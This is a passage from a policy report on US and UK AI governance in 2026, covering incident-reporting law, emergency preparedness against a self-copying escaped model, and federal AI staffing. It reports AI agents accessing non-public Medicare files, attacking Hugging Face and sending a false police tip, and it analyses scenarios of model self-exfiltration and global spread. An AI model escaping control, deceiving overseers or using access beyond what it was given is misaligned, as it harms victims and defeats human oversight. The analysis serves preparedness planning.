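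The definitions also leave out many incidents. In California, developers must report a model that escapes their control if it causes death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around controls only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's 20 unfinished visa applications would probably not have qualified, although Hoefer thinks they look much like a control incident under the federal guidance. Companies are therefore legally required to report mostly disasters, and the guidance that covers warning signs is voluntary.

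Short reporting deadlines help only once a company has noticed the problem. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would have saved a few days at most, while better monitoring would have saved two months. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly leave monitoring to the company's own plan.

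### Will these arrangements last?

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. Trump's orders and both task forces could disappear as quickly after the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029, or sooner if he loses interest. The Accord depends on six companies as well as the president. Laws are harder to undo. Whoever is president, the Pentagon must keep working on its framework for assessing models unless Congress changes the act.

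State laws will outlast Trump's term unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides (pre-empts) them. The president can't repeal them by executive order. The AI Action Plan instead told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they give out certain funds. The Justice Department can also ask a court to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but without a federal law on AI safety, the claim of conflict with a statute has little basis.

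Congress has so far refused to set a single national approach to AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration's National Policy Framework, which asks Congress for a national approach, was still a proposal in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which replaces state rules even where the federal rule is weaker. Companies usually prefer a ceiling because it gives them one set of rules to follow. The two best-developed proposals for reporting differ on which to set.

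The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan is rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict than its own rules, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

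Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In return, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review developers and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

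The draft would also give the government a narrow power that no state has. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model if officials could foresee that it might soon cause extreme harm, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model. These limits would protect developers, including Anthropic, from officials who overreact. They could also leave Commerce with only hours to prove in court that a disaster is likely. The American AI Security Act, which would make NSA reviews compulsory, relies instead on checks before release.

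The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the chances of all these ideas. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they will control both from January. But sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that lapses with the current Congress on 3 January. Chip controls might become law before then through the annual defence bill, since leaders of both parties in the House support adding them.

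The Democrats need Republican votes to pass most bills or override a veto. As Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. With every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto. Wiblin, who openly favours regulation, thinks mandatory incident reporting might attract that much support, but stricter rules probably would not. Attaching a measure to a bill that the president has to sign, such as the defence bill, would make it harder to veto.

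States may move sooner. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and they won full control of six more state governments and the attorney general's offices in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas. More states could copy California or Illinois, which would strengthen companies' case for a federal ceiling and give states more to lose from one.

Congressional committees can also compel companies to provide information without a new law. From January, Democratic chairs can subpoena developers' records and executives, and Democrats have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Leaders have not decided which committee would investigate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

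## Could a government handle an AI emergency?

A duty to report AI incidents is useful only if someone who receives the report can act on it. In late 2026 probably no government could be confident of that. Britain and the United States have crisis staff whose experience with cyber attacks and disease outbreaks would help in some AI emergencies. They are much less ready for a model that escapes its developer's control, because stopping it would take legal powers and technical contacts that they mostly lack. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a few studies by think tanks and small research teams, some simulated meetings, and two incidents in 2026 that tested how quickly bad news reaches officials.

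### Why do risk registers fit AI badly?

Governments usually plan for disasters from a list. The United Kingdom keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk is assigned to a department, which describes the worst plausible case and estimates its impact and its likelihood within the next two to five years. Officials then use the assessment to plan for the most severe risks.

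Ranking risks by expected loss works tolerably for floods, because there are records of past floods. Experts on advanced AI disagree about timing by orders of magnitude, so AI's place in the ranking depends on which expert the department asks. Suppose a flood has a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing £2 billion of damage, an expected loss of £100 million a year. Suppose also that an AI disaster would cost £100 billion. If its yearly chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is £1 billion a year and AI ranks well above the flood. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is £10 million a year and AI ranks well below it.

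*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assessment also leaves out risks that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years, as well as emerging risks beyond its horizon. Some forecasts now put the likelihood of severe AI risks far above that threshold, so the short horizon is probably the bigger obstacle to including them.

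British officials treat AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that weakens the economy and security over years. The Cabinet Office lists it among longer-term challenges and mentions jobs, deepfakes and attacks on supply chains. That is a sensible way to plan for lost jobs, but it leaves a sudden AI crisis without its own entry, and so without the department and plan that an entry brings.

A government can foresee an emergency and still prepare for the wrong version of it. Pandemic influenza ranked first in the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020, and officials based their worst-case pandemic on it. They did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, as happened with Covid-19, and Mengesha and colleagues blame this for an ineffective response. The Cabinet Office has since widened the scenario to cover all five routes of transmission.

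When nobody can agree on the probabilities, planners can use a method called decision-making under deep uncertainty. They consider many possible futures, look for measures that do well in most of them, and revise the plan when warning signs agreed in advance appear. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers have worked this way for years. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends a similar approach for AI, with rules that stay usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, and if-then commitments to tighten controls when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. Xavier has not tested the idea on a real institution.

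### How does capability-based planning work?

Capability-based planning applies the same approach to emergencies. Officials identify the abilities they would need in each of a range of scenarios, then build the ones that recur. The US Department of Homeland Security published a Target Capabilities List in 2007. It derived the list from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list gave terrorism too much weight.

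Mengesha and colleagues, working in a research programme called the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, tried the method on AI in the summer of 2026. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. For each class they fixed three yes-or-no questions in advance, which gave eight possible combinations of answers. For loss of control, they asked whether access to the AI is concentrated in a few hands, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself repeatedly. The team looked for scenarios to match each combination and kept the most severe when several did. The resulting library of 28 scenarios is not free of bias, because people chose the questions, but readers can see where the bias might lie.

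A capability, in this scheme, is an action and its target, such as containing a deployed model. A rater first applies three tests to each capability in each scenario:

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

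The rater then scores effectiveness (E) and side effects (X) from 1 to 3. For effectiveness, 1 means no better than doing nothing and 3 means changing the course of the crisis. For side effects, 1 means they are limited to money and effort, and 3 means harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. Each scenario also has a severity (S), from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

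A government chooses a decision rule, and the capability's result is the share of scenarios in which it passes under that rule. The team does not add these scores together.

| Rule | Condition in a given scenario | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Anything that helps without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Only what changes the outcome |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | What helps and costs only money and effort |
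| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | What helps and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, in existential scenarios only |

The term "no-regret" is used loosely here. A capability can qualify despite significant side effects, and the rule doesn't account for the cost of building it. A government that funded everything near the top of this ranking might well regret some of that spending.

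### What if a model copied itself to rented servers?

Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to servers it has rented from a cloud company. Even without knowing how likely this is, a government can ask who would notice, who would take charge and what they could order.

The developer is best placed to notice that an AI has escaped, because the company's records should show a very large file leaving its network. The cloud company might spot an odd new customer but has little reason to suspect that the customer is an AI. The government would probably hear about the escape from one of these companies, if at all. Federal guidance gives American companies a way to report such incidents, but they don't have to use it. California's reporting law might not require a report either. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) interpret the law in *Stress-testing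 AI incident escalation* to mean that even the escape of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

It is less clear who would lead the response. In the United States, the cyber security agency CISA could treat an AI emergency as a cyber incident, the FBI could treat it as a crime, and the Super Intelligence Force could treat it as a matter for the president. No statute puts any of them in charge. Britain gives each kind of emergency to a lead department, and since the pandemic the Cabinet Office has shared responsibility for the most catastrophic ones.

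Angela Eagle, the UK's security minister, defended this arrangement in July (National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She argued that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies, and that a separate national agency would lack their expertise. This is a good argument where one department clearly knows the subject, but an escaped model would involve several. The technical experts work for the science ministry's AI Security Institute, while other departments deal with crime, networks and foreign governments.

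The legal powers are patchy too. Prosecutors can ask a court for a warrant if they suspect a crime, but it is unclear whom they would suspect when a model acts without instructions. The European Union can have a model withdrawn from its market, but that power is of little use against a model that was never on sale. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a dangerous model, but it is only a proposal. The quickest remedy may be for the cloud company to end the server rental voluntarily. That requires no new law, but an official has to know whom to call at the company and be believed. If the servers are abroad, the official may need another government to contact the company.

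As an illustration, the ability to cut off computing power might count as applicable in this scenario, and as necessary if nothing else would stop a running copy. It would score E = 3 because it changes the outcome while there is only one copy, and X = 2 because other customers could also lose their servers. It would not count as deployable without preparation if officials had never dealt with the cloud company. It would therefore pass the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing rules but fail do-no-harm.

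A week later the effectiveness score might be 1, because the model has copied itself to several countries and stopping one copy achieves little. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If it is impossible, a government can rely only on what it did beforehand to limit what an AI could attack. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, looked at last-resort tools against an AI that has spread worldwide, including specialised AI that would hunt it down. He judged that existing tools were unlikely to work reliably and that the hunting AI might itself get out of control.

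### What did the pilot find?

The team had time to rate only 13 of its 65 capabilities. Its own members did the rating, with at most two ratings per capability, and they say they consider the results tentative. The figures are best read as a demonstration of what a larger panel of experts could produce.

Coordination among domestic institutions and joint action with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. If this result holds up, a government can start on coordination before its experts agree how likely each threat is. Mengesha and colleagues recommend the inexpensive steps of naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which working contacts the government has with developers, cloud companies and allied regulators.

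But coordination seldom decides the outcome. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in about one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing a deployed model passed in about nine (32%). A government that took only the cheap steps could assemble the right people quickly and still have no way to switch the model off.

The biological scenarios each needed only a few of the 13 rated capabilities. Loss of control was the most demanding class, and some of its scenarios needed 12 at once. By the definition of "necessary", the response fails if any one of the 12 is missing, so a government with eight would be no better off than one with four. Real emergencies probably require less, since a late or clumsy response can still limit the damage, and a rater who can't think of a substitute may decide too quickly that none exists.

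The team also measured the gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for the concentration of power, against 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber attacks. The last two are probably lower because public health and cyber security agencies already exist. These figures assume a generic competent government, so finding out what Britain or the United States can actually do would take a separate audit.

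Every scenario counts equally in these results, so the choice of scenarios implicitly treats some kinds of emergency as more likely than others. If the team had collected twice as many cyber attacks, the capabilities for dealing with them would have ranked higher. As a check, the team compared its library with *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK Government Office for Science published in June 2026. It describes five possible worlds but not what the government would have to do in them. Every scenario in the library fits at least two of the five, though some only in a weakened form. However, only 14% fit the slow-moving world called "Slow Burn", and the library as a whole fits a world called "Take-off" better. An official who expects slow progress therefore has less reason to fund the whole list of capabilities.

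The UK already does much of the work of assessing its response capabilities. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of them and included red-teaming for the first time. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK lacks a set of AI scenarios to test those capabilities against. The government also has not made any one body responsible for working out what departments would jointly need in an AI crisis.

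### What do other studies say is missing?

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how the US government would cope with three emergencies: an AI escapes human control after taking over much of AI research, a foreign state steals a powerful model, or an open model helps people make biological weapons. They worried a great deal about detection, because government testers saw models only if companies agreed, and an employee who wanted to warn the government might not know whom to contact. They proposed regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline, resident inspectors, an emergency unit and regular drills.

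Progress on that list has been uneven. American companies can now report incidents to three federal agencies, and the Super Intelligence Force does some of the coordination that Wasil and colleagues wanted from an emergency unit. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but as guests rather than government inspectors. The reports that the 2024 study relied on are no longer compulsory, because President Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

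Wasil and colleagues propose that the government respond to an escaping AI by halting development, securing the model's weights and bringing experts together within 48 hours. No federal agency clearly has the power to halt development. For model theft, Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention, because nobody can recall stolen weights. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also recommends that governments strengthen the protection of weights and of the methods behind them.

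A September 2025 report on legal powers by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, found that the British government could not intervene properly in an AI crisis. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the emergency powers the report called for, which would let the government obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might pull the available levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". He presented emergency preparation as an alternative for Britain to strict rules on the models themselves, which Washington would dislike. He accepted that, as a result, more dangerous models will be in wider use than one would want.

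Britain would also have trouble using such powers, because most leading developers are American. An order to restrict access could protect British networks from misuse by people in Britain, but it would not stop a copy running in Virginia. A sudden cut-off would hurt hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. A minister who can direct an AI company in an emergency could also abuse that power. The concentration of power is one of the four threats in the Arcadia library, so emergency powers may help in one class of scenario and do harm in another. Strict time limits and quick review by a court or parliament would reduce this danger, but they would also slow the response.

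Chatham House, another London institute, examined how a crisis could lead to the international cooperation on AI that has so far failed to appear. Its paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), draws on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In all three, governments built much of their response network after the crisis had begun. The paper concludes from WannaCry that technical experts in different countries can work together directly when ordinary diplomacy is too slow or too political. Chatham House wants governments to set up channels for this kind of work, and to agree on protocols, before an AI crisis.

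These studies differ mainly over what to fix first. Better detection is the obvious place to start if officials learn of incidents too late. Legal powers matter more if they learn in time but can't make a company act. The pilot's finding on loss of control suggests that a government would need both, along with the contacts abroad.

### Have governments practised?

RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", each of which, it says, presents an immediate crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency". Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and had to recommend an American response. Such an exercise can show which options senior people would want and what they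 would argue about, but not whether the agencies could carry out the decision, because no agency has to act on it.

The Future Society, a nonprofit, says it works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to test how existing AI laws would perform in a national security crisis. Such tests could expose gaps in authority that go unnoticed in a simulated meeting.

British ministers have rehearsed other emergencies on a much larger scale. In 2025 the government held Pegasus, which the Cabinet Office calls the country's largest ever pandemic exercise. Eagle told the Lords committee that an exercise on an attack on the homeland would follow in 2027. Some of what officials practise in these exercises, such as making decisions across departments with poor information, would be useful in an AI emergency. But neither exercise seems designed to test whether anyone can get a model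 switched off. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants regular exercises that include the leading AI companies.

Britain has also asked outside experts to scrutinise its plans. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026), the programme covers the most significant risks in the classified assessment. If that assessment lists AI only as a chronic problem, the experts will probably have no plan for an AI emergency to scrutinise.

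### How did governments hear about the incidents of 2026?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event and 10 to 40 days after the company discovered it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours. Such a rule would have removed nearly all of the delay after OpenAI's discovery but, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, not the month or more before the company noticed. The Australian government owned the files, so it could also watch for intruders itself.

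OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. A government may have heard something in private, but an official who read the public disclosure on 16 July could have called in cyber investigators and would have had no particular reason to call OpenAI.

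British campaigners had already recommended that the government learn of new harms "not through the news, but through proven processes of incident reporting", according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. The Hugging Face case shows that those processes should take reports from victims as well as developers.

Gomez and colleagues object that the reporting rules in the EU and California mostly apply only after harm has occurred. In public health, by contrast, a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Their framework applies the same principle to three AI events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. It also groups incidents with a common cause, so that several minor ones can together call for a response.

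The team tested its framework on ten incidents, some real and some constructed. Five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. One of those three was a credible warning that somebody had failed to pass on, which is a concern because the system is meant to catch warnings. The framework's designers also ran the test, and ten cases are too few to show how often it would raise false alarms.

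Grouping incidents could have mattered in 2026. In June and July, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of a health insurance scheme and a software firm on different continents. Someone who knew of both incidents might have suspected a common weakness in how OpenAI supervised its agents. But Australia did not hear about its own incident until September, so no government could have connected the two for most of the summer.

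### Could Washington and Beijing warn each other?

In September 2026, the United States announced an incident channel along with its AI dialogue with China. Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. Wasil and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2024, a way to communicate quickly about AI emergencies that threaten global security.

Such a channel could have helped if the victim of the Hugging Face attack had been a Chinese company. For several days, Beijing would have seen an attack from American systems while OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were behind it. Chinese officials might reasonably have suspected the US government. An early message that Washington had not ordered the attack and was looking for the cause might have calmed them, if they believed it.

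Each side also has reasons to stay silent. A government that reports an escaped model admits that one of its developers lost control, and may reveal how capable the model is. It might also have to ask its rival for help shutting down servers. The two governments can make silence harder to justify by agreeing in advance on a short list of events that always require a call, as countries have done for smallpox. An obvious first entry would be a loss of control that has reached the other country's networks.

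A political dispute could close the channel when it is most needed. Bessent also speaks for the administration on trade, and the trade truce with China runs out in January. If the talks break down, either side might suspend the AI channel in protest. The experience with WannaCry suggests it would help to let technical staff in both countries contact each other directly, even when their ministers are in dispute.

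## Do governments have the staff and tools they need?

If two countries want their technical staff to be able to call each other in a crisis, both governments need to employ some. The US government lost thousands of technical staff in 2025, while its agencies reported many more uses of AI. It can give officials a chatbot within months, but it will probably need years to rebuild the expertise to check the chatbot's work and judge the companies that make it.

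### Why would officials who oversee AI need to use it?

A government that uses AI far less than the companies it oversees may be unable to keep up with them. AI lets a company write more software and run more experiments with the same staff. If officials work at the same speed as before, they can check only a shrinking share of the company's work and have to take its word for the rest. Officials who rarely use AI will also find it harder to judge whether a system can do what its seller claims.

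Supporters of faster adoption suggest that BIS use AI to monitor compliance with the export controls and forecast supply-chain disruptions, and that CISA use it to test important systems continuously for weaknesses. Smugglers and hackers can use AI too, so both agencies could fall behind even if they work as well as they do now. Supporters also worry that an agency that puts off AI for years will adopt it in a rush after a crisis, with no time to test it. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

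Better tools would help officials with licence applications that require them to trace a chain of owners, but would not make up for a lack of will. For example, no software would have settled the dispute between departments that delayed the listing of Megaspeed. Using AI every day also does not make officials experts in it. Drafting letters with a chatbot teaches them little about whether the model behind it could attack a network.

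### How much AI does the US government use?

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the combined list for 2025 has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69% from a 2024 total of about 2,130. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the 69% increase would be about 50%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of the entries were in use or on trial.

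A count of AI uses is a poor measure of how much officials use AI, since one entry might serve three analysts and another a whole department. White House budget official Eric Ueland claimed that over three-quarters of the 24 main federal agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. But only 17 of the 24 (71%) had at least 10,000 civilian employees at the end of 2024, according to figures in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Chatbots are clearly common, but Ueland's figure is too high for civilian staff alone. He may have included contractors or left out some agencies.

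The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. ExecutiveGov reports 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The armed forces may therefore be adopting AI faster than BIS, CISA and CAISI, which are all civilian.

### Who has left, and who has replaced them?

Across the 22 agencies that gave GAO full data, about 378,000 people left in 2025 and 127,000 joined. The losses were heavy in several places that matter for AI policy:

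| Agency | Role in AI policy | Change in civilian staff, December 2024 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Contains BIS and CAISSI | −14.7% |
| Treasury | Helps run the voluntary tests of frontier models | −26.1% |
| Homeland Security | Contains CISA | −0.9% |
| General Services Administration | Buys technology for other agencies | −36.8% |
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Sets hiring policy | −33.9% |

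These totals can hide large cuts at individual agencies. Homeland Security barely shrank, even though CISA lost about a third of its staff. The hiring freeze exempted jobs in immigration enforcement, which the department also handles.

Between 20 January and 31 December 2025, 19,519 people in technology, data and telecommunications jobs left the US federal government, according to Office of Personnel Management data reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). New hires replaced only about 2,300 of them. Agencies laid off about 450, and many of the others retired, resigned or accepted an offer to resign later with pay, though some say they did so under threat of dismissal.

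Few of these people were AI specialists, and it is unclear how many specialists left. Brookings notes that many specialists had joined recently and were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. There may also have been fewer specialists than Buchanan's estimate of more than a thousand. The Biden administration's hiring task force expected about 250 by summer 2024 and planned for another 500 over the following year.

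The IRS, the US tax agency, lost about 40% of its IT staff and 80% of its executives in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). Its chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half the team left, and its research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). The administration hopes that AI will free staff for harder work, but the IRS lost many of the people who would have made that possible. It also has no plan to identify and fill gaps in its AI skills, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

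The administration's best-known remedy is the US Tech Force, which it launched in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 engineers and other specialists, mostly early in their careers, for two years each. By the following spring it had hired about 200 people, but only around 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. It had 500 engineers by 18 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Those 500 equal about 3% of the government's net loss of technical staff in 2025. Some of the recruits replace the kind of young staff who had just left, since the share of federal employees under 30 fell from 8.9% to 7.9% that year.

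### Which obstacles can a government remove quickly?

If BIS wants software that reads licence applications and flags any data centre whose owners resemble a company on the Entity List, it first needs people who can build that software or judge someone else's. Shared hiring lists can save months, because one agency screens the applicants and the others choose from its list. OPM had circulated more than 700 Tech Force candidates this way by April, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. In August, OPM told agencies to put technology at the centre of their recruitment and set a goal that a third of outside hires be early in their careers, according to Newhouse's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026).

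Experienced specialists are harder to attract. Most Tech Force recruits start at grade GS-13 or above, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). In 2025, a GS-13 in Washington started at about $121,000, and the cap on the general federal pay scale was $195,200. Between 2017 and 2023, private employers advertised AI jobs at salaries about 50% higher on average than public employers did, and frontier developers pay far more than the average company. Congress could raise the cap fairly quickly, but agencies need years to build careers that keep people. Brookings found only 160 federal listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and early 2026.

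If the software uses intelligence about smugglers, the engineers need security clearances. In early 2025, the government took about eight months on average to process a top-secret clearance. BIS can avoid some of this delay by hiring people who already have clearances, or by starting others on unclassified work. The government has been overhauling the clearance system since 2018.

BIS might prefer to buy the software, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that government officials said they struggled to find technical experts to assess bids and to understand what AI would cost. Four large buyers, including the Pentagon, did not routinely record what they had learned from earlier purchases. All four agreed to start doing so, which they could do within months.

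US federal agencies begin to plan their budgets about a year and a half before the financial year starts. METR found in 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks about six times as long by the start of the financial year. An agency that specifies a product when planning begins may find it obsolete by the time the money arrives. A pooled fund for technology projects gives agencies more flexibility, but Congress let the fund's authorisation lapse for two months before renewing it.

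The software also needs usable data. BIS's licence files, customs records and foreign company registers may spell the same firm's name three different ways. Someone has to match the records, correct errors and decide who may see which records. Xavier argues that without this work, public bodies cannot run AI that they can audit and explain. BIS could probably prepare one narrow set of records in months, but repairing data across the government would take many years.

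Finally, someone has to authorise the software for use. Federal security reviews assess a system at one moment, and a major change can trigger another review. This suits AI products badly because their makers update them often. Surveying exporters about the software could need separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes six to nine months. A supportive manager can let staff experiment immediately, which technologists told Brookings mattered a lot. Changing the laws behind these reviews would take much longer.

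### What could go wrong if agencies hurry?

Software can repeat one official mistake thousands of times. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year to decide whether they had received too much in benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months when they rightly claimed support. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used risk-scoring software and falsely accused people of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal helped bring down the government. Both schemes, neither of which needed advanced AI, harmed people mainly because officials trusted the results and made them hard to challenge.

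US agencies are supposed to test and monitor "high-impact" AI systems and give people a way to appeal. Brookings found that agencies had not provided some of the required information about these safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use, so outsiders cannot tell whether all the safeguards are in place. The rule also covers only systems that form the "principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can argue that a system is exempt because an official makes the final decision, even if the official nearly always follows the system's recommendation.

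Hurried adoption can also leave agencies dependent on the companies they oversee. Contractors had a part in developing 72% of the fully deployed AI uses whose entries identified the developer. OPM director Scott Kupor conceded a "very heavy reliance on contractors and consultants" in Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*. But the Tech Force's partners include OpenAI, xAI and Palantir. New partners nominate employees for temporary government service and will help Tech Force members find private jobs afterwards. Officials have a reason not to offend or restrict an AI company if they hope to work there in two years or their agency relies on its model.

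Government agencies can suddenly lose access to an AI tool because of a dispute over its terms of use. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over surveillance, autonomous weapons and alleged political bias, the first time it had done this to an American company. A supplier may have good reasons to forbid some uses, and a government to reject those limits, but either decision could leave an agency without the model it has built its work around.

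Security is another reason to be careful with AI software that screens licence applications. The software would hold companies' secrets and could reveal what BIS looks for. An applicant could also hide instructions in a document to trick the software into approving the application.

Wider use of AI would also strengthen whoever directs the government. FedScoop reports that the health department already uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. The same capacity could help an administration oversee AI companies or pursue its political opponents.

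Supporters of adoption reply that in-house experts and competing suppliers would reduce many of these risks. Experts can test a product before officials rely on it, and they can write contracts that make it easier to switch suppliers. An agency that keeps a second supplier's model ready can continue working if it falls out with the first, though this will not help if both models have the same flaw. The reply is convincing, but it depends on experts, and the government has been losing them. Until the government has more experts, BIS could use its software only to choose the order in which officials read applications, and leave every approval and refusal to the officials.

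### Has Britain done better?

By 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It advertised pay packages of up to about £145,000, then roughly $190,000. This was close to the American cap, so pay alone probably does not explain its success in recruiting. The institute also offered researchers access to unreleased models and a lot of computing power. CAISI could offer some of the same work, but it lost two directors in 2026.

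The rest of the British government has found it much harder to recruit. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half the roles in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled the year before. Because of this shortage, the government may be less able to use frontier models than to test them.

International rankings tend to miss such differences. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranked 188 governments in its 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, using 40 indicators of the government, the country's technology sector, and its data and infrastructure. The United States came first, shortly before its government lost thousands of technical staff. Its AI companies raise its score, even though they are hard to oversee partly because of their strength. Xavier similarly argues that indicators like the OECD.AI Index, which combines countries'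 policies with measurable results, do not fully represent the quality of governance.

A more useful measure would be how long agencies take to do their work. Each year, an auditor could record how long BIS takes to identify the owners of a data centre, or how long CAISI takes to test a new model.

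## Are governments preparing for economic disruption?

So far, governments have mostly tried to measure the problem. The US government and several states have begun to collect data on how AI affects jobs, but Congress has not passed any new support for people who lose their jobs to AI.

Every US state already pays unemployment benefits and runs training programmes, whereas officials had to create the chip controls and testing centres from scratch. To prepare for economic disruption, governments therefore mainly have to decide when to expand these programmes. The economic harm from AI may build up over years, with no single event that forces anyone to act. Expanding the programmes too soon wastes money, but if governments wait for proof, many people may already have spent their savings.

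### What has happened to jobs so far?

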